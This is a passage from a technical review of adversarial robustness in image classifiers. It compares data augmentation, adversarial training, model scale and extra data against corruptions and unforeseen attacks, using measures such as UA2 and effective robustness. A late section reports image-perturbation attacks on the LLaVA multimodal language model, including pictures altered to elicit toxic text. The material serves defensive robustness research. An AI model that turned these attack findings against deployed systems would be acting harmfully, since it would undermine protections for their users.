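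The augmentations that help with corruptions differ from those that help most against optimised attacks. In a separate comparison by Kaufmann and colleagues, CutMix and Moex each reached a UA2 of 6.0%, while DeepAugment combined with AugMix reached only 1.8%. The standard network scored 1.0% in that comparison, so small differences from the table above mean little. But in the PixMix paper's tests on CIFAR-10-C, CutMix did not reduce the error, which was 26.5% against 26.4% for standard training.

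CutMix is competitive with weak adversarial training. L2 training with a budget of 1 gives a UA2 of 6.4% but lowers clean accuracy from 76.1% to 69.1%, whereas CutMix raises clean accuracy to 78.6%. On the elastic attack, CutMix has an accuracy of 17.9%, compared with 11.9% for L2 training with a budget of 5. But CutMix's accuracy is only 0.2% under the JPEG attack and 0.1% under the kaleidoscope attack, so an attacker who can choose the attack would almost always succeed.

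Augmentation alone also doesn't stop small pixel attacks on ImageNet. Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues attacked all their ImageNet networks, including those trained with PixMix, and reduced every network's accuracy to zero with an L∞ budget of 2/255, half the usual one.

### Why the ranking reverses

The L2-trained network scores poorly on distorted images partly because it classifies only 56.1% of unaltered images correctly. Unoptimised attacks reduce its accuracy to 43.2%, which is 77% of its clean accuracy. The standard network falls from 76.1% to 55.2%, keeping 73% of its clean accuracy. Adversarial training therefore makes the network worse at recognising images in general, but not unusually sensitive to these random distortions.

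The same pattern appears on ImageNet-R, a set of 30,000 paintings, toys, cartoons and other renditions of ImageNet objects that Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues collected. The error of a ResNet-50 adversarially trained against L∞ attacks rose by 43.5 points, from 25.1% on ordinary photographs to 68.6% on renditions. The standard network's error rose by 56 points, from 7.9% to 63.9%, but was still lower than the adversarially trained network's on renditions. Training with DeepAugment and AugMix gave the lowest error on renditions, 53.2%.

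The other part of the reason is that random training examples almost never show a network its worst case. Suppose an attack has k adjustable settings, and h is the gradient of the loss with respect to them. For a small change of length r,

$$\text{worst increase in loss} = r\,\|h\|_2, \qquad \text{typical random change in loss} \approx \frac{r\,\|h\|_2}{\sqrt{k}}$$

The elastic attack has 100,352 settings, and the square root of that is about 317, so the most damaging small warp raises the loss about 317 times as much as a typical random warp of the same length changes it. A network can therefore handle random warps well even when h is large enough for an attacker to exploit. Adversarial training searches for the damaging directions, which tends to shrink the gradient, as described earlier for Lp attacks. The formula is less accurate for large distortions, but the same reasoning explains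 why success on random distortions is weak evidence of success on optimised ones.

Training on random noise can also make a network overfit to the noise's strength. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion, in *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions*, added Gaussian noise of a fixed strength to every CIFAR-10 training image. The network's loss was lowest at about that strength and higher on images with less noise. In 3,072 dimensions, random noise of a given strength nearly always has about the same L2 length, so the network had hardly seen any smaller changes. Leaving half the images in each batch clean largely solved this and raised accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 80.5% to 85.0%. L2 adversarial training didn't have the problem, because it lowers the worst loss over all changes up to a chosen L2 length.

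### Which corruptions adversarial training helps with

Adversarial training makes networks better at handling some corruptions and worse at handling others. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) explains this in terms of frequencies. Any image is a sum of wave patterns of different frequencies. Low frequencies are broad, gradual changes in brightness, such as a sky that gets lighter towards the horizon, and high frequencies are fine detail.

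They added one wave pattern at a time to CIFAR-10 test images, always with an L2 length of 4, and recorded the error for each frequency. The standard network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. The adversarially trained network did far better at high frequencies and somewhat worse at the very lowest ones. Random noise has relatively much of its strength in high frequencies, while fog and changes of contrast mostly affect low ones. Accuracy on the actual corruptions, averaged over five severities, largely fits this pattern:

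| CIFAR-10-C corruption | Standard (%) | Adversarially trained (%) | AutoAugment (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 82.8 | 78.3 |
| Impulse noise | 54.3 | 68.8 | 85.6 |
| Glass blur | 56.8 | 80.2 | 76.2 |
| JPEG compression | 80.1 | 85.4 | 81.4 |
| Contrast | 82.3 | 77.0 | 95.3 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 72.6 | 94.6 |
| Average of all 15 | 77.3 | 81.0 | 86.1 |

AutoAugment is a set of image operations that a search algorithm chose for accuracy on clean images. Yin and colleagues removed its brightness and contrast operations because the test includes those corruptions. Even without them, AutoAugment had the best average and improved on standard training for 14 of the 15 corruptions.

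Whether adversarial training helps on average depends on the score. Its plain average accuracy is 3.7 points higher than that of standard training, but its mCE is worse, at 108 compared with 100 for the standard network, which serves as the reference instead of AlexNet. Fog accounts for much of the difference. Adversarial training nearly triples the error on fog, from 10.0% to 27.4%, and because mCE averages error ratios, that increase outweighs several improvements on harder corruptions.

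The frequency explanation has limits. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same mix of frequencies as fog. The network became more robust to low-frequency waves, but its accuracy on the heaviest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. They suggest that low frequencies are harder for a network to ignore because they carry most of the content of natural images. They tested the adversarially trained network only on CIFAR-10.

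Frequencies don't explain the reversal under optimised attacks either. According to Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 network trained with AugMix is much more robust than a standard one to middle and high frequencies, and it stays robust to low ones. It looks better than an adversarially trained network on this test, but AugMix adds only about two points to UA2 on ImageNet. The frequency test adds a fixed wave to the image, which is itself an unoptimised distortion. When Yin and colleagues ran PGD against the adversarially trained network, the attack shifted towards lower frequencies, where the network was weaker.

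### Small budgets help with corruptions

Many researchers had concluded that adversarial training doesn't help with corruptions. In the AugMix paper, for example, adversarial training lowered the average error on CIFAR-10-C only from 29.0% to 27.2%, while AugMix lowered it to 12.5%. Kireev and colleagues point out that earlier comparisons often used existing robust networks, with perturbation budgets chosen for resisting attacks. They instead trained a ResNet-18 with a range of budgets. On CIFAR-10-C, standard training gave about 74.6% accuracy, while L∞ adversarial training gave 73.8% with the usual budget of 8/255 and 82.7% with a budget of 1/255. The smaller budget lowered clean accuracy by less than two points.

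The benefit of adversarial training nearly disappears on larger images. On the ImageNet-100 version of ImageNet-C, L2 adversarial training at its best budget raised accuracy from 47.5% to 48.4%, while AugMix with its extra loss term reached 59.3%. Adding RLAT, the fast approximation of perceptual adversarial training, to this AugMix setup raised accuracy to 61.1% but lowered accuracy on clean images from 88.4% to 87.1%. So adversarial training can add a little to good augmentation even when the distortions are random.

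The best budget for corruptions is much smaller than the best budget for optimised attacks. Kireev and colleagues tried L2 budgets of at most 0.2 on ImageNet-100, whereas mUAR in the 2019 tests by Kang and colleagues peaked at a budget of 9.4. An intermediate budget of 0.6 nearly doubled mUAR in the 2019 tests and barely lowered clean accuracy. Nobody seems to have measured both corruption accuracy and UA2 across a full range of budgets, which would show how much protection against optimised attacks a developer can get before corruption accuracy falls.

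### Training with both

Kaufmann and colleagues combined PixMix with L∞ adversarial training on CIFAR-10. They used the TRADES variant of adversarial training.

| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | UA2, CIFAR-10 version (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PixMix alone | 95.1 | 15.0 |
| L∞, budget 4/255 | 89.3 | 37.3 |
| L∞, budget 4/255, with PixMix | 91.4 | 45.1 |
| L∞, budget 8/255 | 84.3 | 41.4 |
| L∞, budget 8/255, with PixMix | 87.1 | 47.4 |

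PixMix raises UA2 by 7.8 points at a budget of 4/255 and by 6.0 points at 8/255. It also raises clean accuracy by two to three points, whereas most ways of increasing UA2 in this literature reduce it. Adding PixMix works better here than doubling the budget, since the network with PixMix at 4/255 beats the one without it at 8/255 on both measures.

Kaufmann and colleagues don't test why the combination works. One plausible reason is that adversarially trained networks tend to memorise their training images, and PixMix makes memorising harder by pairing each image with different patterns every time. The earlier results with generated images fit this explanation, because L∞ training at 4/255 on that far larger dataset did slightly better than PixMix on both measures. If variety is the main benefit, PixMix may add less when a developer already has that much data. The UA2 gain is an average,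 and the paper doesn't report whether PixMix improves union accuracy.

No one seems to have published a repeat of this experiment on ImageNet or on a large model. The closest test on larger images is by Kireev and colleagues, who combined AugMix with RLAT, but they used a ResNet-18 on 100 classes and tested against random corruptions instead of optimised non-Lp attacks. CIFAR-10 results may well not carry over to ImageNet here, since small-budget adversarial training gained eight points on CIFAR-10-C and less than one on ImageNet-100.

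Recent work mostly still treats the two kinds of distortion separately. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) calls augmentation a dominant approach to corruption robustness. In *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025) train on generated images redrawn in different artistic styles and reach 93.54% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C. *Deep Positive-Negative Prototypes for Adversarially Robust Discriminative Prototypical Learning* (2025) tests several kinds of adversarial training on CIFAR-10-C, and its new method beats ordinary adversarial training by only 0.57 points.

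*Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification* (2025) describes RobustAugMix, which combines data augmentation with adversarial training. It replaces one of the two random copies in AugMix's extra loss term with a PGD-attacked image, so the network learns to give similar predictions for the original, a random variation and an adversarial one. On X-ray images, the network stayed robust to noise and attacks, though it gave up some accuracy under attack for higher clean accuracy. This tradeoff may arise because the classification part of the loss uses only clean images.

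## Does adversarial training on larger models and more data widen the protection?

Developers can train larger networks on far more pictures instead of varying a fixed set. This clearly improves robustness to other Lp attacks. More data also seems to help against non-Lp attacks such as snow and warping, at least on CIFAR-10, but larger networks have given mixed results against them. Nobody seems to have tested the largest robust networks against non-Lp attacks.

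### How AdvXL made large-scale training affordable

Until 2024, the largest adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers had about 200 million parameters, and the main obstacle to training larger ones was the amount of computation required. Each attack step requires a forward and backward pass through the network, so training with three-step PGD takes four such passes per image, compared with one for ordinary training. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced AdvXL, a two-stage method that reduces this computation.

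The first stage is long, but it takes about an eighth as much compute per image as the second. It shrinks each picture to 112×112 pixels, which a vision transformer cuts into 49 patches instead of 196, so each pass takes about a quarter of the compute. It also uses one attack step instead of three, which halves the number of passes. The second stage is short and uses full-size pictures with three attack steps.

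Wang and colleagues tested these ways of saving computation on a ViT-B trained on ImageNet, under L∞ attacks of 4/255. Shrinking the images in the first stage lowered accuracy from 54.5% to 52.5%. Randomly hiding three quarters of the patches saves as much computation but lowered accuracy to 46.5%. Using three attack steps in the first stage instead of one brought no gain. Without the second stage, accuracy was only 39.3%.

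A billion web pictures also have no class labels, only captions. AdvXL turns each caption into a list of numbers with a text encoder from a CLIP-style model, whose weights stay fixed. The image encoder learns to produce a similar list for the matching picture. For picture i in a batch of n, the main part of the loss is

$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{\exp(u_i \cdot t_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}\exp(u_i \cdot t_j/\tau)}$$

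where u is the output for a picture, t the output for a caption, and τ a number, learned during training, that controls how sharply the loss separates good matches from bad ones. Suppose there are two captions, τ is 0.1, and a picture has a similarity of 0.3 to its own caption and 0.1 to the other. The fraction is then about 88%. An attack that changes both similarities to 0.2 lowers it to 50%. The encoder trains on the attacked picture with the original caption, so it learns to restore the match. In the second stage, it trains on ImageNet's ordinary labels.

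The largest AdvXL network, a ViT-g with about a billion parameters, first trained on 5.12 billion images, many of them repeats, at 84×84 pixels. It then trained on 38.4 million at 224×224 and 6.4 million at 336×336. This took about 15 times the compute of the previous best network, not counting that network's pretraining. Wang and colleagues estimate that using full-size images and strong attacks throughout would have taken about 20 times as much compute as their method.

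### Better protection against L2 and L1 attacks

All the networks below trained only against L∞ changes of up to 4/255. The accuracies are from AutoAttack, at the usual ImageNet budgets.

| Network | Clean (%) | L∞ (%) | L2 (%) | L1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L, tested at 224×224 | 77.0 | 57.7 | 47.0 | 22.2 |
| The same ConvNeXt-L, tested at 336×336 | 78.2 | 59.4 | 56.2 | 33.8 |
| Swin-L | 78.9 | 59.6 | – | – |
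| AdvXL ViT-H | 83.9 | 69.8 | 69.8 | 46.0 |
| AdvXL ViT-g | 83.9 | 71.0 | 70.4 | 46.7 |

The ViT-g beat the earlier records by 11.4 points on L∞, 14.2 on L2 and 12.9 on L1, so its gains were slightly larger on the two attacks it had never seen than on the one it trained on. It is still 24 points less accurate under L1 than under L∞, though, and the ConvNeXt-L at 336×336 is 26 points less accurate.

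The first two rows show why picture size matters. Enlarging a picture from 224 to 336 pixels per side multiplies the number of values by 2.25. A change that looks the same then has the same L∞ size, but its L2 length is 1.5 times as large and its L1 length 2.25 times as large. Testers keep the L2 and L1 budgets at 2 and 75, so those attacks become weaker. Simply testing the ConvNeXt-L on larger pictures raised its L2 accuracy by 9.2 points and its L1 accuracy by 11.6. AdvXL's largest networks finished their training at 336×336, so the second row is the fairer comparison, and the published gains are measured against it. Using the first row would make the ViT-g's lead look larger, at more than 23 points on both attacks.

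The high L2 score is also less surprising because L∞ training already covers many L2 changes, and covers more of them on larger pictures. An L2 change of 2 spread evenly over a 336×336 picture moves each value by only 0.9 brightness levels, compared with 1.3 at 224×224. L1 attacks overlap much less with L∞ training, so the L1 gain is better evidence that scale widens the protection.

Among the largest models, increasing size alone helped little. ViT-H and ViT-g were trained on the same data for equally long. ViT-g, the larger of the two, used 60% more compute but scored only 1.2 points higher against L∞ attacks, 0.6 against L2 and 0.7 against L1, and it did no better on clean images.

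### More data or a larger network?

Wang and colleagues also varied the network, the data and the length of training. In the table, "images seen" is the number of images processed in the first stage, including repeats, and compute is relative to the first row. ImageNet-21K is a larger version of ImageNet with about 13 million labelled pictures. LAION-400M contains about 400 million captioned web pictures, and DataComp-1B contains about 1.3 billion.

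| Network | Data added to ImageNet | Images seen | Compute | Clean (%) | L∞ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | None | 256 million | 1 | 73.4 | 53.0 |
| ViT-L | None | 256 million | 3 | 75.0 | 55.0 |
| ViT-H | None | 256 million | 11 | 76.7 | 54.8 |
| ViT-L | ImageNet-21K | 256 million | 3 | 75.8 | 56.1 |
| ViT-L | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 7 | 77.2 | 58.3 |
| ViT-H | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 13 | 79.0 | 60.5 |
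| ViT-L | LAION-400M | 2.56 billion | 18 | 80.5 | 62.2 |
| ViT-H | DataComp-1B | 5.12 billion | 53 | 83.3 | 68.2 |

A larger network helps only if it is trained on enough data. Moving from ViT-L to ViT-H lowered L∞ accuracy by 0.2 points with ImageNet alone, even though the ViT-H trained with an extra attack step, but raised it by 2.2 points with ImageNet-21K added. For the ViT-L, adding ImageNet-21K without training longer raised accuracy by 1.1 points, and then training three times as long added another 2.2.

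The biggest gain, 7.7 points, came when the ViT-H's training data changed from ImageNet-21K to DataComp-1B. The new data had about 100 times as many different pictures, but the switch also came with 6.5 times as much training and replaced labels with captions, so the table can't separate the effects of these changes. The table also covers only L∞ attacks, so we don't know which of the changes improved robustness to L2 and L1 attacks.

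The best L∞ results on CIFAR-10 also rely on very large amounts of data. The 73.71% network of Bartoldson and colleagues, described earlier, ranks first on RobustBench and was trained with 300 million generated images, or 6,000 for each original training image. A modified version, MeanSparse, scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, but an attack that approximates the gradient of the added step lowered its accuracy to 73.10%.

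*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) found that increasing network size helped less after adversarial pretraining than after other kinds of pretraining. The study took 40 pretrained networks with 5 to 90 million parameters and trained each against L∞ attacks on six small datasets, including ones of flowers and aircraft. It then compared them under L∞, L2 and L1 attacks, random corruptions and no attack, giving each network points for every other network it beat, so the scores reflect rank rather than accuracy. Going from about 30 million to about 90 million parameters raised the average score by 80% for self-supervised pretraining and 43% for supervised pretraining, but by only 12% for adversarial pretraining. Only five of the 40 networks had adversarial pretraining, and the medium-sized ones among them already ranked high, which left less room to improve.

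The same study offers some evidence that larger networks have broader robustness. It compared how networks ranked under different kinds of perturbation, and the average correlation between rankings was 0.85 among large networks and 0.61 among small ones. A choice that works well against one perturbation is therefore more likely to work well against the others when the networks are large. However, none of the perturbations was an optimised non-Lp attack.

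### Do larger networks also resist non-Lp attacks?

Li and colleagues tested this in 2023 with the six unseen attacks described earlier, two Lp and four non-Lp. Besides accuracy, they report adversarial effective robustness, which is a network's average accuracy under the unseen attacks minus a forecast based on its accuracy under the training attack:

$$\text{AER}(f) = R_{\text{unseen}}(f) - \beta\left(R_{\text{seen}}(f)\right)$$

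Here β is a straight line fitted to many networks. On ImageNet, each extra percentage point of accuracy under the training attack raises the forecast by about 0.56 points. For a ConvNeXt-L with 57.8% accuracy under the training attack, the forecast is 28.6%. It scored 28.0%, which is 0.6 points below the forecast, so its adversarial effective robustness is −0.6.

They concluded that scaling up a model "dramatically impairs" this measure for unseen attacks. Each row in the table below compares the smallest and largest network in a family. They based their conclusion on the first three families. The last two come from their ImageNet ranking, with forecasts from the same fitted line.

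| Family | Training attack (%) | Unseen attacks (%) | Gain on unseen attacks | Forecast gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 60.9 → 64.8 | 33.6 → 33.9 | 0.3 | 1.9 |
| ResNet, ImageNet | 32.0 → 43.6 | 13.7 → 17.2 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| ConvNeXt with convolutional stem, ImageNet | 52.7 → 57.8 | 26.9 → 28.0 | 1.1 | 2.9 |
| ConvNeXt, ImageNet | 51.7 → 58.8 | 25.0 → 30.1 | 5.1 | 4.0 |
| Swin, ImageNet | 52.1 → 59.8 | 24.7 → 29.9 | 5.2 | 4.3 |

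Larger networks were more accurate under unseen attacks in every family, so "impairs" refers only to the comparison with the forecast. In the first three families, the gain was well below the forecast. The WideResNet gained 0.3 points when it grew from 36 million to 415 million parameters. In the last two families, the gain slightly exceeded the forecast. The large networks in those families may have had different pretraining from the small ones, so the extra gain isn't necessarily due to size.

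The averages also don't show how much of each gain comes from non-Lp attacks. In the third family, the average gain of 1.1 points over six attacks totals 6.7 points. If the two Lp scores each rose by 3.3 points, less than the 5.2-point rise under the training attack, the four non-Lp scores didn't improve on average. The same is possible in the first two families. In the Swin family, by contrast, the total gain is 31 points. Even if both Lp scores rose by 7.7 points, as accuracy under the training attack did, the non-Lp scores must have risen by about four points each on average.

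The largest ImageNet networks in this ranking have about 200 million parameters, a fifth as many as AdvXL's ViT-g. If the ViT-g followed the fitted line, it would average about 36% under the six unseen attacks, compared with 30.1% for the best of the 20 ImageNet networks that Li and colleagues list. This forecast could be wrong, because networks of the same family can depart from the line as they grow, as the table shows.

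### Extra and generated training data

More data gives more consistent gains. Li and colleagues compared three versions of one large WideResNet on CIFAR-10.

| Extra training data | Training attack (%) | Unseen attacks (%) | Adversarial effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.2 | 29.4 | −2.2 |
| Generated images | 66.2 | 33.7 | −2.1 |
| Real images | 66.0 | 34.0 | −1.7 |

With extra data, accuracy under unseen attacks rose by more than four points, about what one would expect from the nine-point rise under the training attack. This is a benefit for a developer who cares about the number of successful attacks. The paper's summary lists extra data among the techniques with "limited or no benefit", which is true only of the last column. Generated images worked nearly as well as real ones, which is useful where real pictures are scarce.

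Some of the four-point gain again comes from the two Lp attacks. The gain looks larger on the CIFAR-10 version of UA2, which contains no Lp attacks. Kaufmann and colleagues used 50 million generated images for the scores mentioned earlier. L∞ training scored 51.5%, compared with 41.5% without extra data, and L2 training scored 51.2%, compared with 45.8%.

The two L∞ networks had different training budgets, so the ten-point difference isn't purely an effect of the data. A network from the PixMix comparison described earlier is a closer match because it trained at the same budget, 4/255, as the network with generated images. It used no extra data and scored 37.3%, about 14 points lower, but it also used the TRADES variant of adversarial training, which may account for some of that difference. In the same-budget comparison, generated data also raised clean accuracy, from 89.3% to 92.4%.

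CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, and adversarially trained networks easily memorise them. ImageNet has about 25 times as many, so extra images may help less there. No one seems to have published a UA2 comparison on ImageNet that varies only the amount of adversarial training data.

### What the ImageNet UA2 scores show about size

The adversarially trained networks that Kaufmann and colleagues tested on ImageNet do seem to improve with size.

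| Network | Parameters | Training budget (L∞) | Clean (%) | L∞ at 4/255 (%) | UA2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 26 million | 8/255 | 54.5 | 38.9 | 10.0 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 89 million | 4/255 | 76.1 | 58.0 | 22.3 |
| ViT-B | 87 million | 4/255 | 76.8 | 57.1 | 25.8 |

The two larger networks, the ConvNeXt-B and the ViT-B, have more than twice the UA2 of the ResNet-50. Higher clean accuracy explains only part of this, because UA2 is 18% of clean accuracy for the ResNet-50, 29% for the ConvNeXt-B and 34% for the ViT-B. However, the networks also differ in architecture, training recipe and perturbation budget. The ConvNeXt-B's budget is uncertain because the paper gives it as 4/255 in one place and 8/255 in another.

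A newer architecture and whatever changed in the training recipe with it seem to matter more than the number of parameters. Li and colleagues tested ResNets and a ConvNeXt-B that one research group had trained against the same L∞ budget. Moving from ResNet-50 to ResNet-152, which has more than twice as many parameters, raised average accuracy under the six unseen attacks by 3.5 points. Moving from ResNet-152 to ConvNeXt-B, which is about one and a half times as large, raised it by 9.7 points.

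### Robust encoders in multimodal models

A robust image encoder can also be used in a multimodal language model, which describes pictures or answers questions about them. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) put several encoders into LLaVA, an open model that normally uses CLIP to process pictures. They retrained the connection between each encoder and the language model, then attacked the pictures with L∞ changes of up to 8/255.

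The table shows averages over two captioning datasets and four question-answering datasets. The caption score, CIDEr, measures how closely the model's captions match captions written by people, and higher is better.

| Image encoder | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | Answers, clean (%) | Answers, attacked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, no adversarial training | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.5 | 0.0 |
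| FARE | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5 | 14.2 |
| ViT-B, adversarially trained on ImageNet | 54.3 | 7.3 | 36.6 | 10.1 |
| AdvXL ViT-H | 82.9 | 32.9 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| AdvXL ViT-g | 85.7 | 34.4 | 45.8 | 22.4 |
| AdvXL ViT-L, without ImageNet training | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9 | 25.9 |

FARE adversarially trains CLIP on ImageNet while keeping its outputs close to the original ones, so developers can put it into an existing model without retraining the rest. The AdvXL encoders are trained without this restriction, and their caption scores under attack are more than twice FARE's. Encoder size again matters little. The ViT-g is only slightly better than the ViT-H, and the smaller ViT-L beats both. The ViT-L was trained on captioned web pictures and did not go through the final training on ImageNet labels. That final training seems to remove information that a language model needs.

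Malik and colleagues conclude that adversarial pretraining on images paired with text is the critical factor, and that scale without text is not enough. Their results support the first claim better than the second, because all their encoders without text pretraining were adversarially trained only on ImageNet, which has about a thousandth as many images as DataComp-1B. A fair test of the second claim would need an encoder adversarially trained on a billion images without captions.

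Whether further adversarial training works also depends on how robust the encoder is. When Malik and colleagues adversarially trained LLaVA with ordinary CLIP as its encoder, the caption score on clean pictures fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and accuracy under attack stayed at zero. With the AdvXL ViT-L as the encoder, the same training raised the caption score under attack from 41.6 to 43.5 and the accuracy of answers under attack from 25.9% to 30.2%. Updating the encoder as well made the model less robust, so the gains came from adapting the language model and its connection to the encoder.

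These results show some carryover to stronger attacks, because the AdvXL encoders were trained at 4/255 and faced attacks twice as large. The encoders also made LLaVA less likely to produce toxic text when an attacker altered a picture for that purpose, a goal nobody had trained it to resist. The captioning and question-answering tests all use L∞ changes, so they don't show how well the encoders work on images with snow or warping.

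### How to settle the question

There appears to be no published test of AdvXL, or of any other robust network with a billion parameters, on ImageNet-UA or under LPIPS-bounded attacks. A first test would be easy to run, since the AdvXL weights and the ImageNet-UA attacks are both public and no training is needed. But it wouldn't separate the effect of model size from that of training data, because AdvXL's largest networks were also trained on the most data.

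A controlled experiment would train one architecture at several sizes, say ViT-B, ViT-L and ViT-H, each on 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion images. The smaller datasets should be random samples of the largest, so that only the amount of data changes. All nine networks would use the same L∞ budget, image resolution and training recipe. Training length needs its own comparison, because larger datasets usually come with longer training.

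Each network would also need a counterpart with the same size and data but no adversarial training, because scale helps ordinary networks too. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* found that, among 36 ordinary networks, the success rate of black-box distortions fell 13.4 points with each tenfold increase in size and 3.2 points with each tenfold increase in data. If scaling raises UA2 from 20% to 35% in the adversarially trained networks and from 5% to 20% in their counterparts, the benefit of adversarial training stays at 15 points, and scale has helped both equally. If the counterparts rise only to 10%, the benefit grows to 25 points, which would show that scale widens the protection.

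The tests should cover L1 and L2 attacks, the eight core ImageNet-UA attacks and LPA, and record the result for every image so that union accuracy can also be calculated. The non-Lp attacks should use stronger search methods than plain PGD. People should also label a sample of the attacked images from each network, because otherwise the largest networks' correct answers could be marked wrong.

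## Do large pretrained models resist unforeseen attacks more than their clean accuracy predicts?

Large pretrained models probably resist unforeseen attacks more than their clean accuracy predicts, but it is unclear by how much. Even without adversarial training, they have a far higher UA2 than a standard ResNet-50. Part of that gain goes along with higher clean accuracy, and part may come from attacks failing to find inputs that the models would misclassify.

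### Effective robustness

Suppose network A classifies 80% of ordinary photographs and 75% of unfamiliar ones correctly, while network B scores 90% and 76%. B is more accurate on the unfamiliar photographs, but it loses 14 points where A loses five. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, use this example to argue that a robustness score should subtract what clean accuracy already predicts. They call the remainder effective robustness:

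$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta\left(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{clean}}(f)\right)$$

Here β(x) is the accuracy that ordinary networks with clean accuracy x usually reach on the harder test, based on a line fitted to many such networks. Li and colleagues' measure in the previous section works the same way, but it uses accuracy under the training attack instead of clean accuracy, and these networks weren't trained against an attack.

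A straight line fitted to raw accuracies can predict values below 0% or above 100%, so Taori and colleagues rescale both axes with the logit, ln(p/(1 − p)), before fitting the line. On this scale, the distance from 80% to 90% is the same as the distance from 5% to 10.6%.

Across 78 standard ImageNet networks, clean accuracy almost perfectly predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2, a second test set of new, unaltered photographs collected in the same way as the original. The main exceptions had trained on far more data, and they scored only about one to two points higher than their clean accuracy predicted. A ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images scored slightly lower than predicted.

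A network can also have high effective robustness and still be a poor choice. On a test of consistency between neighbouring video frames, adversarially trained networks scored an average of 6.7 points higher than their clean accuracy predicted. But adversarially trained ResNet-50s were 8.5 points less accurate on the same test than ordinary ones, because they had lost so much clean accuracy.

### Why attacks don't follow the line

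A standard ResNet-50 and the L∞-trained ViT-B described earlier have almost the same clean accuracy, 76.1% and 76.8%. Under an L∞ attack of 4/255, the ResNet-50 scores 0.0% and the ViT-B 57.1%, so a line predicting accuracy under attack from clean accuracy could not fit both models.

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, offer an explanation. In their simplified model, the images of two classes form two round clouds of points, and a classifier separates them with a flat boundary. A change in the data moves the clouds in a direction Δ. The two accuracies are then related by

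$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}) = a\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{clean}}) + b\,\cos(\theta,\Delta)$$

The function Φ⁻¹ stretches the scale much as the logit does, θ is perpendicular to the decision boundary, and a and b are the same for every classifier. If the change Δ is unrelated to the classifier, it is nearly always almost perpendicular to θ. ImageNet has 150,528 values per image, so the cosine of the angle between Δ and θ is typically about 1/388. The last term is then close to zero, and all classifiers fall close to one line.

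An attacker who knows the network can instead point Δ directly against θ. This makes the cosine −1 and the last term 388 times as large. The same Δ may hardly affect another classifier with the same clean accuracy but a different θ. This is why clean accuracy predicts so little about robustness to attacks, while the training method can matter a great deal.

The attacks in UA2 are also optimised against each network, so we have no reason to expect a single line to fit all networks. A line can still fit networks that share an architecture and similar training.

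### A worked example with ConvNeXt

Kaufmann and colleagues compared ConvNeXt V1 and V2 at three sizes each. V2 adds self-supervised pretraining and a new normalisation layer, which rescales signals inside the network. None of the six networks was adversarially trained.

| Parameters | V1 clean / UA2 (%) | V2 clean / UA2 (%) | Gain in UA2 | V2 above straight line | V2 above logit line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
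| 28–29 million | 82.1 / 5.1 | 83.0 / 9.8 | 4.7 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| 89 million | 83.8 / 9.7 | 84.9 / 14.9 | 5.2 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| 198 million | 84.3 / 10.6 | 85.8 / 19.1 | 8.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |

The last two columns show V2's effective robustness relative to lines fitted to the three V1 networks. On the straight line, UA2 rises by about 2.6 points for each point of clean accuracy. The line predicts a UA2 of 12.3% for the middle V2 network, which scores 14.9%, 2.6 points higher. By this measure, about half of V2's gain at equal size remains after allowing for its better clean accuracy.

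That conclusion is fragile. The line is fitted to only three points, and the two larger V2 networks have higher clean accuracy than any V1 network, so their predictions are extrapolations. The result also depends on the shape of the line, because on the logit scale the largest V2 network is only half a point above the prediction.

The logit line also looks more believable outside the ConvNeXt family. For a standard ResNet-50, the straight line predicts a UA2 of −10%, which is impossible, while the logit line predicts 0.8%, close to the measured 1.6%. One match with a different architecture proves little, but it is a reason to doubt the larger estimate. V2 clearly has a higher UA2 than V1 at the same size, but the table doesn't establish that V2 is more robust than its clean accuracy predicts.

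Making ConvNeXt-V2 bigger raises UA2 only up to a point. UA2 rises from 9.8% for the smallest network in the table to 19.1% for the largest, but the "huge" version, with about 660 million parameters, scores 17.7%. (The paper's main text reports 19.1% for the "huge" version, but its accuracies under the eight attacks average 17.7%.) Kaufmann and colleagues conclude that scaling up the architecture alone brings diminishing returns.

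Extra training on the larger ImageNet-21K also barely raised UA2. In the 198-million-parameter network, clean accuracy rose from 85.8% to 87.3%, while UA2 went from 19.1% to 19.2%.

### DINOv2's lead

DINOv2 ViT-L is the clearest case of a network doing better than its clean accuracy suggests. Its UA2 is 27.7%, compared with 19.2% for the ConvNeXt-V2-L with extra training, although its clean accuracy is lower (86.1% compared with 87.3%). At DINOv2's clean accuracy, the ConvNeXt-V1 lines predict a UA2 of 15.4% (straight) or 20.6% (logit), about 12 and 7 points below its actual score.

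About two thirds of DINOv2's lead over ConvNeXt-V2-L comes from kaleidoscope, where it is 30 points better, and JPEG, where it is 14 points better. Under glitch it is almost four points worse. As described earlier, kaleidoscope does nearly all its damage before any optimisation, so DINOv2's advantage there may mean that it copes well with shapes covering an object, which is useful but different from resisting an attacker.

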